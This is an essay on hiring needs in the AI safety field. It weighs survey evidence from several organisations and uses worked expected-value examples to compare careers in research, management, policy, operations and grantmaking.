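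BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar needs among technical, policy and communications teams. Employers had trouble finding people who could lead work without much guidance and who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a strong record from another field, since few candidates had five years of experience in AI safety. Most of the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of knowledge about AI safety, and recommends its own course as the remedy. Its interest in the course doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but the interviews alone wouldn't establish it.

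In 2025, 38 leaders of organisations working to make advanced AI go well answered a survey by 80,000 Hours. Its newsletter *Survey results* lists the people these leaders found hardest to hire: excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The newsletter doesn't include the number of leaders who named each group or the number of people who received the survey.

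Several respondents were more encouraging to newcomers than the MATS interviewees. They said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship to be hired. They made an exception for technical research, the field MATS concentrated on, so the two groups may have differed because they were discussing different jobs.

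### How much better the first choice is than the second

Selective hiring would matter less if employers valued their second choice almost as much as their first. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of effective altruism leaders, and published the results in January 2025. It also helped send a shorter survey to about 100 other organisations, but only seven replied. One set of questions asked respondents how much money, in a typical hiring round, would make up for hiring their second choice, and how much for leaving the post empty.

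| Average compensation needed | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| For hiring the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| For leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

By these averages, the second choice at either level would provide about two thirds of the value of filling the post, so R is about two thirds of V in the formula for counterfactual impact. If the employer would certainly have hired the second choice, the person who gets the job adds about a third of that value, plus the value of whatever the second choice does elsewhere.

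The figures are rough. Answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few large answers can dominate an average. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several found these questions especially hard. The forum's organisers also chose guests mainly to discuss effective altruism's branding and funding, so the answers reflect the wider movement more than AI safety.

For junior posts, the median respondent valued their second-choice candidate at about $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the full cost of hiring someone. If so, many employers would gain little or nothing by hiring their second choice, and some would sensibly leave the post empty. The first choice would then be harder to replace, because p, the chance that somebody else fills the post, would be low even with many applicants.

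Earlier surveys produced much larger sums. In 2017 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire had been unavailable for three years. The average was $1.2 million for a junior hire and $7.6 million for a senior one, although the medians were only $250,000 and $1 million. The question concerned people who had already been selected and partly trained, and it assumed that nobody else could employ them during the three years either. Rethink Priorities adds that it made no allowance for a replacement. The fall in the averages is therefore weak evidence about whether talent has become less scarce.

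### The jobs that employers advertise

Job postings show which skills employers want without relying on monetary estimates. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations, each labelled with the main skills it required. Research skills appeared in 43% of postings, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21%, operations and information security in about 19% each, and management in 14%. These shares overlap because a posting can carry several labels. The operations figure is too high because that label also covered strategy until mid-2024.

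The mix varied a great deal between employers.

| Employer or role | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
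| Leadership roles at any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

The grouping is approximate and leaves out many small companies. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, accounted for more than half of the postings from public institutions. It sought software engineers in a much larger share of its postings than other public institutions did.

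Information security was the most common skill in AI company postings, and it also ranked first in the 2023 survey of experts. Few programmes train people for this work. Almost half of the postings that asked for policy, software engineering or data skills also asked for research skills. Only 9% of leadership roles listed research as a main skill, though many of those jobs probably require some understanding of it.

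The number of job advertisements measures demand but not supply. A hundred postings for researchers may each attract 30 good applicants, while ten for chiefs of staff attract none. The board also omits jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior posts. Job seekers can use the postings to see which skills employers combine and where the openings are, but they would need to know about the other applicants to identify a shortage.

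### Are generalists the scarcest?

In April 2026 the organisers of a new training programme for generalists argued that generalists were now harder to find than researchers. They had run talent programmes for two years and spoken with about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. They said a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The roles they listed as hardest to fill included programme managers, founders, communications specialists, chiefs of staff and senior operations staff.

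The organisers gave a plausible reason for the shortage of generalists. More than 20 fellowships train researchers, and perhaps seven train people for other work. A newcomer who wants to do research can take a course, then a fellowship, then a junior post, and can cite each one when applying for the next. People who want to run an organisation have no comparable path, so some who would make good managers go into research. The organisers said that the lack of generalists limited what the field could achieve with its money and ideas more than the lack of researchers did. They did not claim that generalists do more good than researchers.

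The organisers see many hiring rounds, so their testimony is useful, but they didn't identify the employers and were recruiting for a programme that their argument supports. The number of applicants who count as qualified also depends on how much knowledge of AI safety an employer requires. The organisers accepted that specialists in finance, law or human resources could usually start without that knowledge, but treated it as a requirement for jobs such as programme management.

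The disagreement is mainly about that requirement. A reader who did this kind of work at a think tank replied that a good programme manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management skills take much longer to teach. One of the organisers answered that a programme manager in a small AI safety group makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that newcomers can take months to make them well, if they ever do. Another reader, who had spent more than 12 years building organisations, was repeatedly rejected at the first stage for having no background in AI safety. If two or three weeks is enough time to learn enough about the field, employers are causing part of the shortage by rejecting experienced managers who lack that background.

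Two people who were trying to move into such jobs tested the claim independently that spring. They approached about 20 organisations, completed seven interviews, including one follow-up, and received one written reply. The answers were mixed. The leader of a small, established research organisation said hiring generalists was not among its main problems, because a personal referral had filled its latest operations vacancy. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the roles they handled each year were related to operations. Others reported that open hiring rounds attracted few applicants, or applicants who knew too little about the field.

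Most of the organisations hired generalists through personal connections. This may explain why one leader saw no shortage while others did, since an organisation with good contacts can fill its posts without learning how hard it would be to recruit strangers. Several interviewees thought the field had plenty of motivated junior people but too few senior ones with experience of business, government or other sectors. In hiring, some put commitment to reducing AI risk first, while others prioritised professional skill. One senior recruit with no background in AI safety learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. This supports the think-tank manager's view, though a single success can't show how often such hires fail.

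Eight conversations, mostly with governance and field-building groups, can't settle the matter, and the interviewers acknowledged that their own job searches inclined them to see a gap. But their distinction between junior and senior generalists fits the other evidence. Respondents to the Meta Coordination Forum survey rated leadership and strategy 6.8 out of 7 for value to the effective altruism movement over the next five years, the highest score of any skill, and they also rated management highly. 80,000 Hours' respondents named chiefs of staff. The case for a shortage of experienced people who can run organisations is therefore much stronger than for a shortage of people willing to do operations work.

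A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimates that between 30 and 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and says that they leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. When hiring grantmakers, foundations often have to choose between committed people with little experience and experienced outsiders who may judge projects by different standards. Hiring an experienced person from within the field takes them away from other AI safety work, most of which is also short of senior people.

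### How little is public about policy hiring

Leaders have asked for more policy experts in almost every survey since 2017, but they have said little about which jobs these people would do. In 2024 yams and colleagues left governance organisations out of their rankings because they had too little information. MATS's later interviews included only a few policy employers. The fullest public account of hiring by governance teams appears to date from 2023, when nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda. Some company teams also wanted people to help put policies into practice.

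Policy employers in the MATS interviews wanted candidates with direct government experience. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials turn a proposal into a rule. Employers thought people learned much of this only by working in government, and wanted more internships there. They also valued people who could explain technical matters to officials, work with opponents and accept partial victories.

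80,000 Hours' respondents thought one to three years of policy experience, including legal work or public consultations, was enough to be useful. BlueDot's example of a policy lead has worked directly with government and has a strong network there and a record of turning research into briefings. Employers may have been describing jobs at different levels. Neither source gives the number of vacancies at each level or the number of applicants.

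Formal requirements further reduce the number of candidates. Much of the work requires living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. This may be why European citizens who know about AI appeared among the hardest people to find. Between 15 and 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work, and at least a few have left places unfilled. They may have lacked suitable applicants or set their standards too high, but no one has published the figures that would show which.

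## How to read a talent survey when choosing a role

Leaders list European citizens who know about AI among the people they find hardest to hire, but that doesn't tell any particular European whether to apply for a policy job. An applicant needs to know what would change if they took the job, which depends on the other candidates and on what the applicant would do otherwise.

### Four meanings of "need"

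Leaders who say that their organisation needs researchers may be thinking of any of four quantities:

- The average value of the people already in the role.
- The value of one more hire, after subtracting the cost of paying and supervising them.
- The difficulty of filling the post, such as the length of the search or the number of failed attempts.
- The gap between the person who gets the job and whoever the employer would have hired instead.

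The average value of an organisation's employees, the value of one more hire, and the value of that hire over the runner-up can differ greatly. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and moved about $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. The average was therefore $4 million per employee, but one more employee would not have moved another $4 million. If a new researcher makes the recommendations 2% more effective, which is worth $2 million a year, and costs $100,000 in salary and $1 million in senior colleagues' time, that hire adds $0.9 million. If the runner-up would have cost the same and made the recommendations 1.8% more effective, the person who gets the job adds only $0.2 million more than the runner-up would have, a twentieth of the average.

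The employer should use the $0.9 million to decide whether to hire anyone. The applicant should start from the $0.2 million.

Supervision costs can make candidates look further apart than they are. In another of 80,000 Hours' illustrations, one candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and supervising either would cost $100,000. After that cost, the first is worth $50,000 and the second $10,000, so an employer might truthfully call the first five times as valuable. But hiring the first instead of the second adds $40,000 a year, which is the same as the difference between them before supervision costs.

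A post can also be hard to fill without being especially valuable. It may pay badly, or the employer may want an unusual combination of skills. In the comments on Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025; EA stands for effective altruism), a careers service for animal charities reported that it had to readvertise 18% of its high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The service classed jobs as high-impact partly because they needed scarce skills, so some of that difference follows from its definition.

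### What an application is worth

Suppose employers say they need both researchers and operations staff, and someone is considering one post of each kind. The figures are in the same units of impact.

| | Research post | Operations post |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the applicant's work | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the runner-up's work | 9.5 | 3 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 3 |
| Applicant's chance of getting the job | 10% | 30% |
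| Value of applying | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The research post is worth more to the field, but applying for the operations post is worth 18 times as much as applying for the research post, because somebody nearly as good will do the research job if the applicant doesn't get it.

This calculation assumes that each runner-up would do nothing useful after losing the job. Suppose instead that both would find other work in the field worth 80% of what they would have produced in the job. The research runner-up would then produce 7.6 elsewhere, and the operations runner-up 2.4. The research application is now worth 10% of (0.5 + 7.6), or 0.81, and the operations application is worth 30% of (3 + 2.4), or 1.62. Operations is still better, but only by a factor of two. If the operations runner-up could find no other useful work, the two applications would be equally valuable when the research runner-up's other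 work was worth 8.5.

The employer might also leave the post empty, and even a small chance of this matters a great deal when the runner-up is strong. If the chance were one in five for the research post, the applicant would add 10 minus 80% of 9.5, which is 2.4, and applying would be worth 0.24 even without any freed-up value.

The applicant must also subtract the value of the work they would give up. If their present work is worth 1 unit to the field and nobody would replace them, they shouldn't accept the research job under the original assumptions, because it adds only 0.5. The operations job would still be a net gain of 2, so applying for it would be worth 0.6.

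People can usually apply for both jobs, so the calculation matters most to someone deciding which skill to spend a year learning. An estimate that combines a low chance of being hired with a large lead over the runner-up is suspect, because an employer would probably notice an obvious lead and be more likely to hire the applicant. Both figures can be right if the applicant has an ability that is hard to demonstrate, but people often overrate themselves.

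### When ten out of nineteen leaders agree

Suppose that 10 of the 19 people who answer a survey say the field needs more information security experts. If they are a random sample of a large group, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that group who would agree runs from about 32% to 73%. The sample is too small to show whether a minority or a large majority of the group would agree.

Rankings are even less reliable. Suppose 10 of the 19 respondents name security experts, 6 name policy experts, and 3 name both. Then seven name only security and three name only policy. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time, so the survey is weak evidence that the whole group would put security first.

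The interval is narrower if the group being surveyed is small. The 2023 survey of AI safety experts went to 54 people, and 19 replied. If those 54 were the only people whose opinion mattered, 10 votes out of 19 would give an interval of about 35% to 69%, provided the people who replied were like those who didn't.

The interval is wider if respondents have influenced one another. People who attend the same meetings and read the same articles may give similar answers for the same reasons. If 19 answers carry only as much information as 8 independent ones, the interval runs from about 23% to 80%. In the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, four respondents worked at Open Philanthropy and three at 80,000 Hours. The charity had more confidence in its 2017 and 2018 results because they were similar. But the second survey was partly a repeat of the first, because the charity had invited the 2017 participants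 again and thought they might have been influenced by reading the earlier results.

Confidence intervals don't account for bias in who is invited to take a survey. If nobody in the network through which people are invited knows a group, that group can't report what it lacks, however many people respond.

Respondents also usually answer for their own organisation, so adding up their answers can count the same shortage several times. If ten groups each lack a head of operations, and one of them recruits the head of operations from an eleventh group, ten groups still lack one. The recruiting group has filled its vacancy, but the field has gained only whatever the person does better in the new job. Asking leaders what the whole community needs avoids this problem, but they then have to judge organisations they don't run.

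### How large a donation would make up for losing a colleague?

The most controversial survey question came from 80,000 Hours, which asked leaders how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years.

| Compensation needed | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 median | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018 median | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2018 average | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
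| 2018, 10th percentile | $60,000 | $380,000 |
| 2018, 90th percentile | $3.2 million | $20 million |

In 2018, nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire asked for $10 million or more. Typical junior jobs included research assistant, administrator and web developer. Readers wondered why organisations that valued such people so highly weren't hiring faster and were turning away applicants who seemed qualified.

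The compensation an organisation says it would need for losing a colleague depends on the value of extra money to it as well as the value of the person. Suppose that losing a colleague would reduce an organisation's impact by 30 units. If another $1 million would let it produce 10 more units, it would need $3 million to make up the loss. If it already has nearly all the money it can use, and another $1 million would add only 1 unit, it would need $30 million. 80,000 Hours thought respondents should have considered passing spare money to other projects, but wasn't sure they had.

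The question was also about people the organisations had already hired. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) explained that future hires were worth less because somebody still had to find, train and learn to trust them, and some would not work out. The organisations were small and could each absorb only a few new people a year, so they could value their existing staff highly, want the best possible person for each place, and still reject many reasonable applicants. The 80,000 Hours employee who wrote the question had asked about past hires because leaders would find it hard to predict the value of future ones, but said in the comments on the post that this framing had probably been a mistake.

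80,000 Hours thought the figures were most relevant to people who already had one of these jobs and were thinking of leaving to earn money and donate it to the same organisation. It was less clear whether they helped somebody with a job offer. One commenter pointed out that most of the costs of hiring such a person, including training and the risk of a poor fit, were still to come. The question's author agreed that the figures would be too high for somebody with an offer, but argued that donations spent on new staff would involve the same costs. The commenter replied that organisations which limited their own growth would probably spend extra money on something else, such as higher salaries or grants. This seems right for these organisations, since 80,000 Hours had said they hired slowly because they were limiting their growth.

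Leaders had also often answered after only a couple of minutes' thought, and the middle 80% of answers for a senior hire spanned a factor of more than 50. The survey is decent evidence that leaders would have given up far more than a salary to keep good staff, but very weak evidence about the value of one more applicant.

80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an employer either a new applicant or a sum of money to give to any projects in the world. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by the same percentage as the last hire seemed to be. The question would measure the gap between candidates and would not depend on how much money the employer already had.

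A 2024 Rethink Priorities survey asked separately how much more valuable the first-choice candidate was than the second, and how valuable it was to fill the post at all. It also asked how much money the whole community would need to make up for not having someone with the lifetime potential of a typical junior hire. The average answer was about $2 million, 23 times the average gap between the first and second choices for a junior post. The lifetime figure may help someone who recruits people into the field, but it doesn't help someone already in the field choose between two jobs.

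Even the reported gap between the first and second choices, a median of $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one, may be too large. A commenter on Ball's post calculated that the averages, taken literally, imply that employers should be equally happy with their first choice working about two thirds of the week and their second choice working full time for the same pay. The commenter doubted that this was true of most jobs. Respondents probably knew how well their first choice had turned out, while the second choice was more abstract.

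Hiring also involves luck. Even the SAT, a long and carefully designed American college entrance test, often can't identify the best of a group of good students. If an employer would pick three or four different people by running the same hiring round five times, the person hired in any one round is unlikely to be far ahead of the runner-up.

### How "talent-constrained" misled people

*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (Todd, 2015) encouraged readers to think about which people a cause lacked as well as how much money it lacked. Large donors had begun to fund some of these causes, so organisations could afford staff they couldn't find. Much of the confusion came from the phrase "talent-constrained", which 80,000 Hours and others sometimes applied to an organisation if a person who could get a reasonably important job there would contribute more by taking it than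 by earning to give.

That definition only covers people who could get the job, a condition many readers missed. One commenter in 2018 thought the comparison with "funding-constrained" had caused the error. An organisation short of money can use the next donation, but these organisations couldn't use the next talented applicant. The commenter thought they were really short of capacity to take people on.

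This misunderstanding hurt people who planned around it. *The career and the community* (2019) says it led talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for jobs in effective altruism that they couldn't get, and then to become disillusioned with the movement. The writer, who worked in AI safety, had also expected the field to be easy to enter. They didn't remember reading this in any article and had mostly picked it up from other students. Another commenter in 2018 imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who gives up a promising career, spends a long time applying unsuccessfully and ends up worse off than before.

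*Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2018, tried to correct the phrase. Its examples of specific needs in AI included people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff and who understood the long-term issues. The article also warned that a shortage doesn't make jobs easy to get. Typical hiring processes accept 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3 to 30%. Raising salaries may not help much either. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff gives everyone a 10% rise to attract one more person, the rises cost as much as another salary, so hiring that person costs about twice their salary.

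The new wording, "skills gap", had problems too. *The career and the community* argued that people who heard it might neglect contacts and credentials, which can matter just as much in policy work. The phrase also didn't distinguish between junior and senior jobs. The commenter who had imagined the management consultant suspected that organisations focused on the long-term future would hire everyone who met their very high standards for senior roles, such as leading a research group, but that for junior roles they would run out of supervisors long before they ran out of good applicants. The commenter suggested that employers publish the number of applicants per place, so that people could see how likely they were to need another plan.

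### Hundreds of applicants and nobody hired

The same argument resumed in 2025. Ball had applied for about 25 jobs in effective altruism since January. Most had attracted 300 to 400 applicants and one more than 1,200, and Ball concluded that the supply of candidates far exceeded demand. Some employers disagreed. A staff member at 80,000 Hours said that five hiring rounds there had drawn between 91 and 137 applicants each, and another commenter guessed that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications had been worthless. *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, by an 80,000 Hours adviser, describes job seekers struggling to find work while organisations struggle to hire.

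A role can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill, because each requirement removes most of them. Suppose 400 people apply to run a research programme. If 5% know enough about AI safety, 10% have managed people and 20% can accept the salary and location, and these qualities are unrelated, then only 0.1% of applicants have all three. The employer can expect 0.4 suitable candidates on average, and about two times in three there will be none.

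The number of applicants is therefore a poor guide to anyone's chances. If the employer hires somebody, the average applicant's chance is 1 in 400, but a person who meets all three requirements may be the only one who does, and most of the others have no chance. Someone who meets two of the requirements may do better to acquire the third than to send out more applications.

An employer can also leave a post empty after meeting someone who could have done it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. 80,000 Hours notes that one bad hire can temporarily undo the work of several good ones. Suppose that a good hire would add 10 units of value and a bad one would subtract 15. The employer should then hire only people who are more than 60% likely to be good, and should turn down someone with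 a 55% chance, even though that person would more likely than not do well. A trial project or a reference from a trusted colleague could raise the employer's estimate above 60% without making the candidate any better at the job.

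## When a strong researcher does more good in management, policy, operations or grantmaking

Many people who apply for AI safety jobs outside research fail because they know too little about the field. Strong researchers already know it, so they are plausible candidates for hard-to-fill jobs such as managing a research team or deciding which projects to fund. Whether a researcher does more good in such a job depends on how valuable their research would have been and on who else would take it.

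### Managing and mentoring

Mentors help less experienced researchers choose a question, design experiments and notice when a result is wrong. According to 80,000 Hours' *Research management*, research managers choose between an institution's projects, coordinate the people working on them, raise money and explain the results. One person may do both jobs.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and produces 8 units of impact a year. A junior colleague produces 2 units a year alone, and 4 with four hours of supervision a week. If the researcher spends 20 hours a week supervising five juniors, their own output falls from 8 to 4 while the juniors' combined output rises from 10 to 20, so the total rises from 18 to 24. The researcher should supervise because each weekly hour of supervision adds 0.5 units a year, compared with 0.2 for an hour of research. Research would be the better use of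 their time only if they produced more than 20 units a year alone.

Supervision is worth more if the employer couldn't hire the juniors without it, and hiring managers told MATS in 2025 that they couldn't. Each junior then adds all 4 units, or 1 for each hour of supervision, and only a researcher who produces more than 40 units alone should refuse. But this arithmetic treats research hours as interchangeable, and someone who loses half the week to meetings may lose more than half their research, because hard problems need long uninterrupted stretches.

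Mentors need research skill to do the job, and research managers need enough of it to follow the work. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd compared these jobs to technical programme management in software companies, where a manager who can't code will struggle. He thinks technical skills are harder to learn on the job than operational ones, and that this is why most people who take these jobs are former researchers. Most research managers at MATS have some academic experience, though they have also come from data science, consulting and start-ups.

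Kidd is a physicist who left research. He ran a local effective altruism group during his doctorate in Australia and was one of five participants in the MATS pilot. After he gave the organisers a list of suggestions, they invited him to help run the next round. He has led the programme since most of them moved on. He told Haimes that he had wanted more contact with people than research gave him, so his stated reason was temperament rather than impact. Claire Short, another former MATS participant, joined the staff as a research manager, but Kidd said that relatively few others had taken such jobs.

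Employers' reports are the main evidence that supervisors are scarce, but plenty of researchers will supervise a fellow for a few months when somebody else recruits and pays the fellow. Kidd reports that 275 people applied to be MATS mentors for a single summer programme. MATS rejected about 80% of them, and Kidd thinks at least 100 of those rejected were good enough. Employers may still lack people to manage staff all year round, but a researcher who only wants to mentor on a fellowship has many competitors.

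The usual objection is that great researchers often make poor managers. Designing good experiments doesn't prepare someone to deal with an unhappy employee, and a fairly ordinary researcher can be an excellent research manager. A researcher may also take over a team out of duty when nobody else will, which hides the shortage of managers from outsiders.

Suppose Fay would produce 8 units as a researcher and Gus would produce 4. As a full-time manager, Gus would raise the output of each of five juniors by 2 units. If he manages and Fay does research, they add 8 + 10 = 18 units. Swapping roles would be better only if Fay raised each junior's output by more than 2.8 units, since 4 + 5 × 2.8 is also 18. She would have to be enough better than Gus at managing to make up for the 4 units of research the group would lose.

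### Moving into policy

Policy staff turn research into something a government can act on, such as a briefing, a technical standard or a clause in a bill. A researcher can judge whether a proposed safety test would measure the intended danger and whether a company's account of its own system is plausible, while officials without technical training have to rely on someone else's judgment.

Leaders have repeatedly asked for policy experts in surveys. John Teichman of MATS told a reader that employers want people who understand AI safety, know how institutions work and can put broad ideas into effect in government. 80,000 Hours says in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that when governments founded AI safety institutes, they had to find hundreds of people with technical governance experience who would choose public service over better-paid corporate jobs, and that many came from nonprofits.

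One advocate argues that governance researchers have already produced about a dozen good proposals that nobody is drafting into language legislators could pass. The organisers of the training programme for generalists also believe the field has more policy ideas ready for use than people able to get them adopted. Both stand to gain if others accept this view, but if they are right, a governance researcher's next paper is worth less than the work of getting an existing proposal adopted.

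The strongest objection to moving a researcher into policy work is that they may be bad at it, since employers find that many technically strong candidates don't know how government operates. Suppose, as in the O-ring model, that the value of a policy brief is the quality of its technical content multiplied by the quality of its political judgement. A researcher who is new to government might manage 0.9 on the technical content and 0.3 on the politics, for a brief worth 0.27. An experienced official with a modest grasp of AI might manage 0.5 and 0.9, for a brief worth 0.45. Together, they could produce one worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The researcher would therefore add 0.36 by joining the official, compared with 0.27 by writing the brief alone.

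The results of policy work are also hard to see. A grantmaker who works on AI governance argues that advocates get weak and slow feedback, and that experienced ones often disagree about which of their actions helped. A researcher who moves into policy may therefore never find out whether the move was right. The same argument partly weakens the objection about inexperience. If years of advocacy teach people little about which policies to push for, a newcomer isn't far behind on that question, though they still have to learn practical things such as which office to call.

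Researchers can try other work part-time before switching to it. One who spends a day a week advising officials gives up about a fifth of their research, or 1.6 units out of 8, and can find out whether they are good at advising. MATS recommends placing people directly in congressional offices, think tanks and government agencies, because people learn much less from policy projects they do in isolation.

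### Running operations

Operations staff make everyone else more productive by building the systems an organisation runs on, according to 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a review based largely on a 2017 survey and advice from 12 people who had done such work. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, also from 80,000 Hours, lists the posts that fast-growing groups now struggle to fill, including chief operating officer, chief of staff, recruiting lead and programme manager. A group without a capable head of operations may have to stop hiring because nobody can run recruitment or handle extra contracts.

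Suppose that a researcher who produces 8 units of work a year is considering a post as head of operations. With this person in the post, the organisation could take on three more researchers, who would each produce 4 units a year, or 12 in total. Suppose also that the next candidate would do the job well enough for the organisation to take on two more researchers, who would produce 8 units. By taking the post, the researcher would then add only the third hire's 4 units and give up 8 units of their own work.

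The researcher adds 12 if the post would otherwise stay empty and 4 if someone else would fill it. If e is the probability that it would stay empty, the expected gain from moving is 12e + 4(1 − e), or 4 + 8e. That is more than the 8 from staying in research when e is above one half, so the researcher should move only if the post would more likely than not stay empty.

This threshold depends on what everyone involved would otherwise do. The calculation so far assumes that the runner-up and the new researchers would do nothing else useful, and that nobody would take over the researcher's old job. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

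| What changes | Gain if the post would stay empty | Gain if the runner-up would fill it | Research given up | Move if the chance of an empty post is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| The runner-up goes to another group and lets it hire one more researcher | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Someone otherwise idle takes over the research job and produces 5 | 12 | 4 | 3 | Always worth moving |
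| Each new researcher would have produced 1 unit elsewhere | 9 | 3 | 8 | 83% |
| Each new researcher would have produced 2 units elsewhere | 6 | 2 | 8 | Never worth moving |

A head of operations who makes it possible for an organisation to hire three people from other safety groups has mostly moved researchers around within the field. The case for taking the job is much stronger if the new hires come from outside the field, or are able junior researchers who can't find a position in it.

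The value of the person's own research matters as much. In the original case, someone who produces 6 units should move if the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty is above 25%, and someone who produces 10 should move if it is above 75%. Anyone who produces more than 12 should stay in research even if the post would otherwise stay empty.

This calculation can also use the share of time the job would otherwise be vacant in place of the probability. If the researcher would do the job for two years, and the employer would need more than a year to find somebody else, the researcher does more good by taking it. An applicant can ask how long the employer has been looking and whether anyone has turned the job down.

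The main objection to moving a researcher into operations is that research skill helps less there than in management, policy or grantmaking. Organisations can usually hire accountants, lawyers and recruiters from other industries. MATS hires only 2 to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, and Kidd told Haimes that he saw no lack of qualified applicants. He also complained that effective altruists had spent years using "operations" for everything except research, which hides the difference between running an office and managing a technical project. A researcher has a real advantage in managing a technical project but hardly any in running an office. Many of these organisations are still small, so even senior staff may have to do routine administration.

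80,000 Hours reported in its article on comparative advantage that several people who could have done research had gone into operations and probably had more impact there. It also said that the community might need researchers even more, and that the standard for success in research was higher than it first appeared. These judgements date from 2018 and are based on people the charity knew, so they show that such a move can work, but not how often it does.

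### Deciding what to fund

Of these roles, grantmaking has the largest figures. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate these grants. If that is right, Coefficient's planned spending alone comes to between $17 million and $33 million per investigator.

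Besides sorting applications, grantmakers write calls for proposals, look for founders, check references, and advise the people they have funded. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, encouraged the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered the idea before, but decided to go ahead because of his advice and the grant. Another grantmaker flew abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation.

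Research skill helps a grantmaker judge whether a plan could work and whether the applicant can carry it out. It also helps them describe work that nobody has proposed yet. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient, says he spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals by describing the research he wants to fund or pitching ideas to promising researchers.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) to recruit more of them. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, the money usually sat in an account for another year. He added that Coefficient's hiring rounds routinely closed with fewer hires than planned, and that when a strong candidate declined an offer, Coefficient often ended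 up with one fewer grantmaker instead of a slightly worse one. If he is right, a grantmaker is much harder to replace than the head of operations in the example.

But a grantmaker who directs $30 million adds only the difference between the good that money does and the good it would have done without them. Suppose a dollar spent after a year's delay does 80% as much good as a dollar spent now. A grantmaker who gets $30 million out a year earlier then does as much good as an extra $6 million in grants. If the funder could instead give the money away at once after light checks and still get 90% of the value, the gain falls to $3 million. The gain would be larger if the backlog never cleared, because the money would then wait more than a year. A researcher could compare these sums with the most the same funder would pay to keep their research going.

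The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether the money had to wait. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to such groups. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might want money from other funders, might be waiting for Coefficient to review it, or might have spending plans that were good but below Coefficient's standard. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. His reply is reasonable, but it means that some of the money waits because Coefficient thinks it can do better by waiting. The case for another grantmaker therefore depends on how much better Coefficient's carefully chosen grants are, which outsiders can't easily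 check.

Another reader of Muehlhauser's post estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and wondered whether some grantmakers should move into direct work. A Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low and the ratio the wrong measure, since grants bring in people who aren't yet in the field. The reader who gave the estimate was mostly unconvinced, because at some ratio there would clearly be too many funders. Another commenter argued from experience that founding one organisation is usually better than persuading others to found a couple, since it is hard to pass on a vision or find a talented founder who isn't already doing something as good. For a researcher who could lead an organisation, this is probably a better objection to grantmaking than the ratio.

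Grantmakers at smaller funders may do less good. Kidd told Haimes that these funders find it very hard to identify worthwhile projects that Coefficient hasn't already funded. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends grantmaking as a career, and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and the reviewer's former employer. It warns that newcomers outside Coefficient are unlikely to direct $30 million in their first year, but notes that a few million dollars can pay dozens of people for several years.

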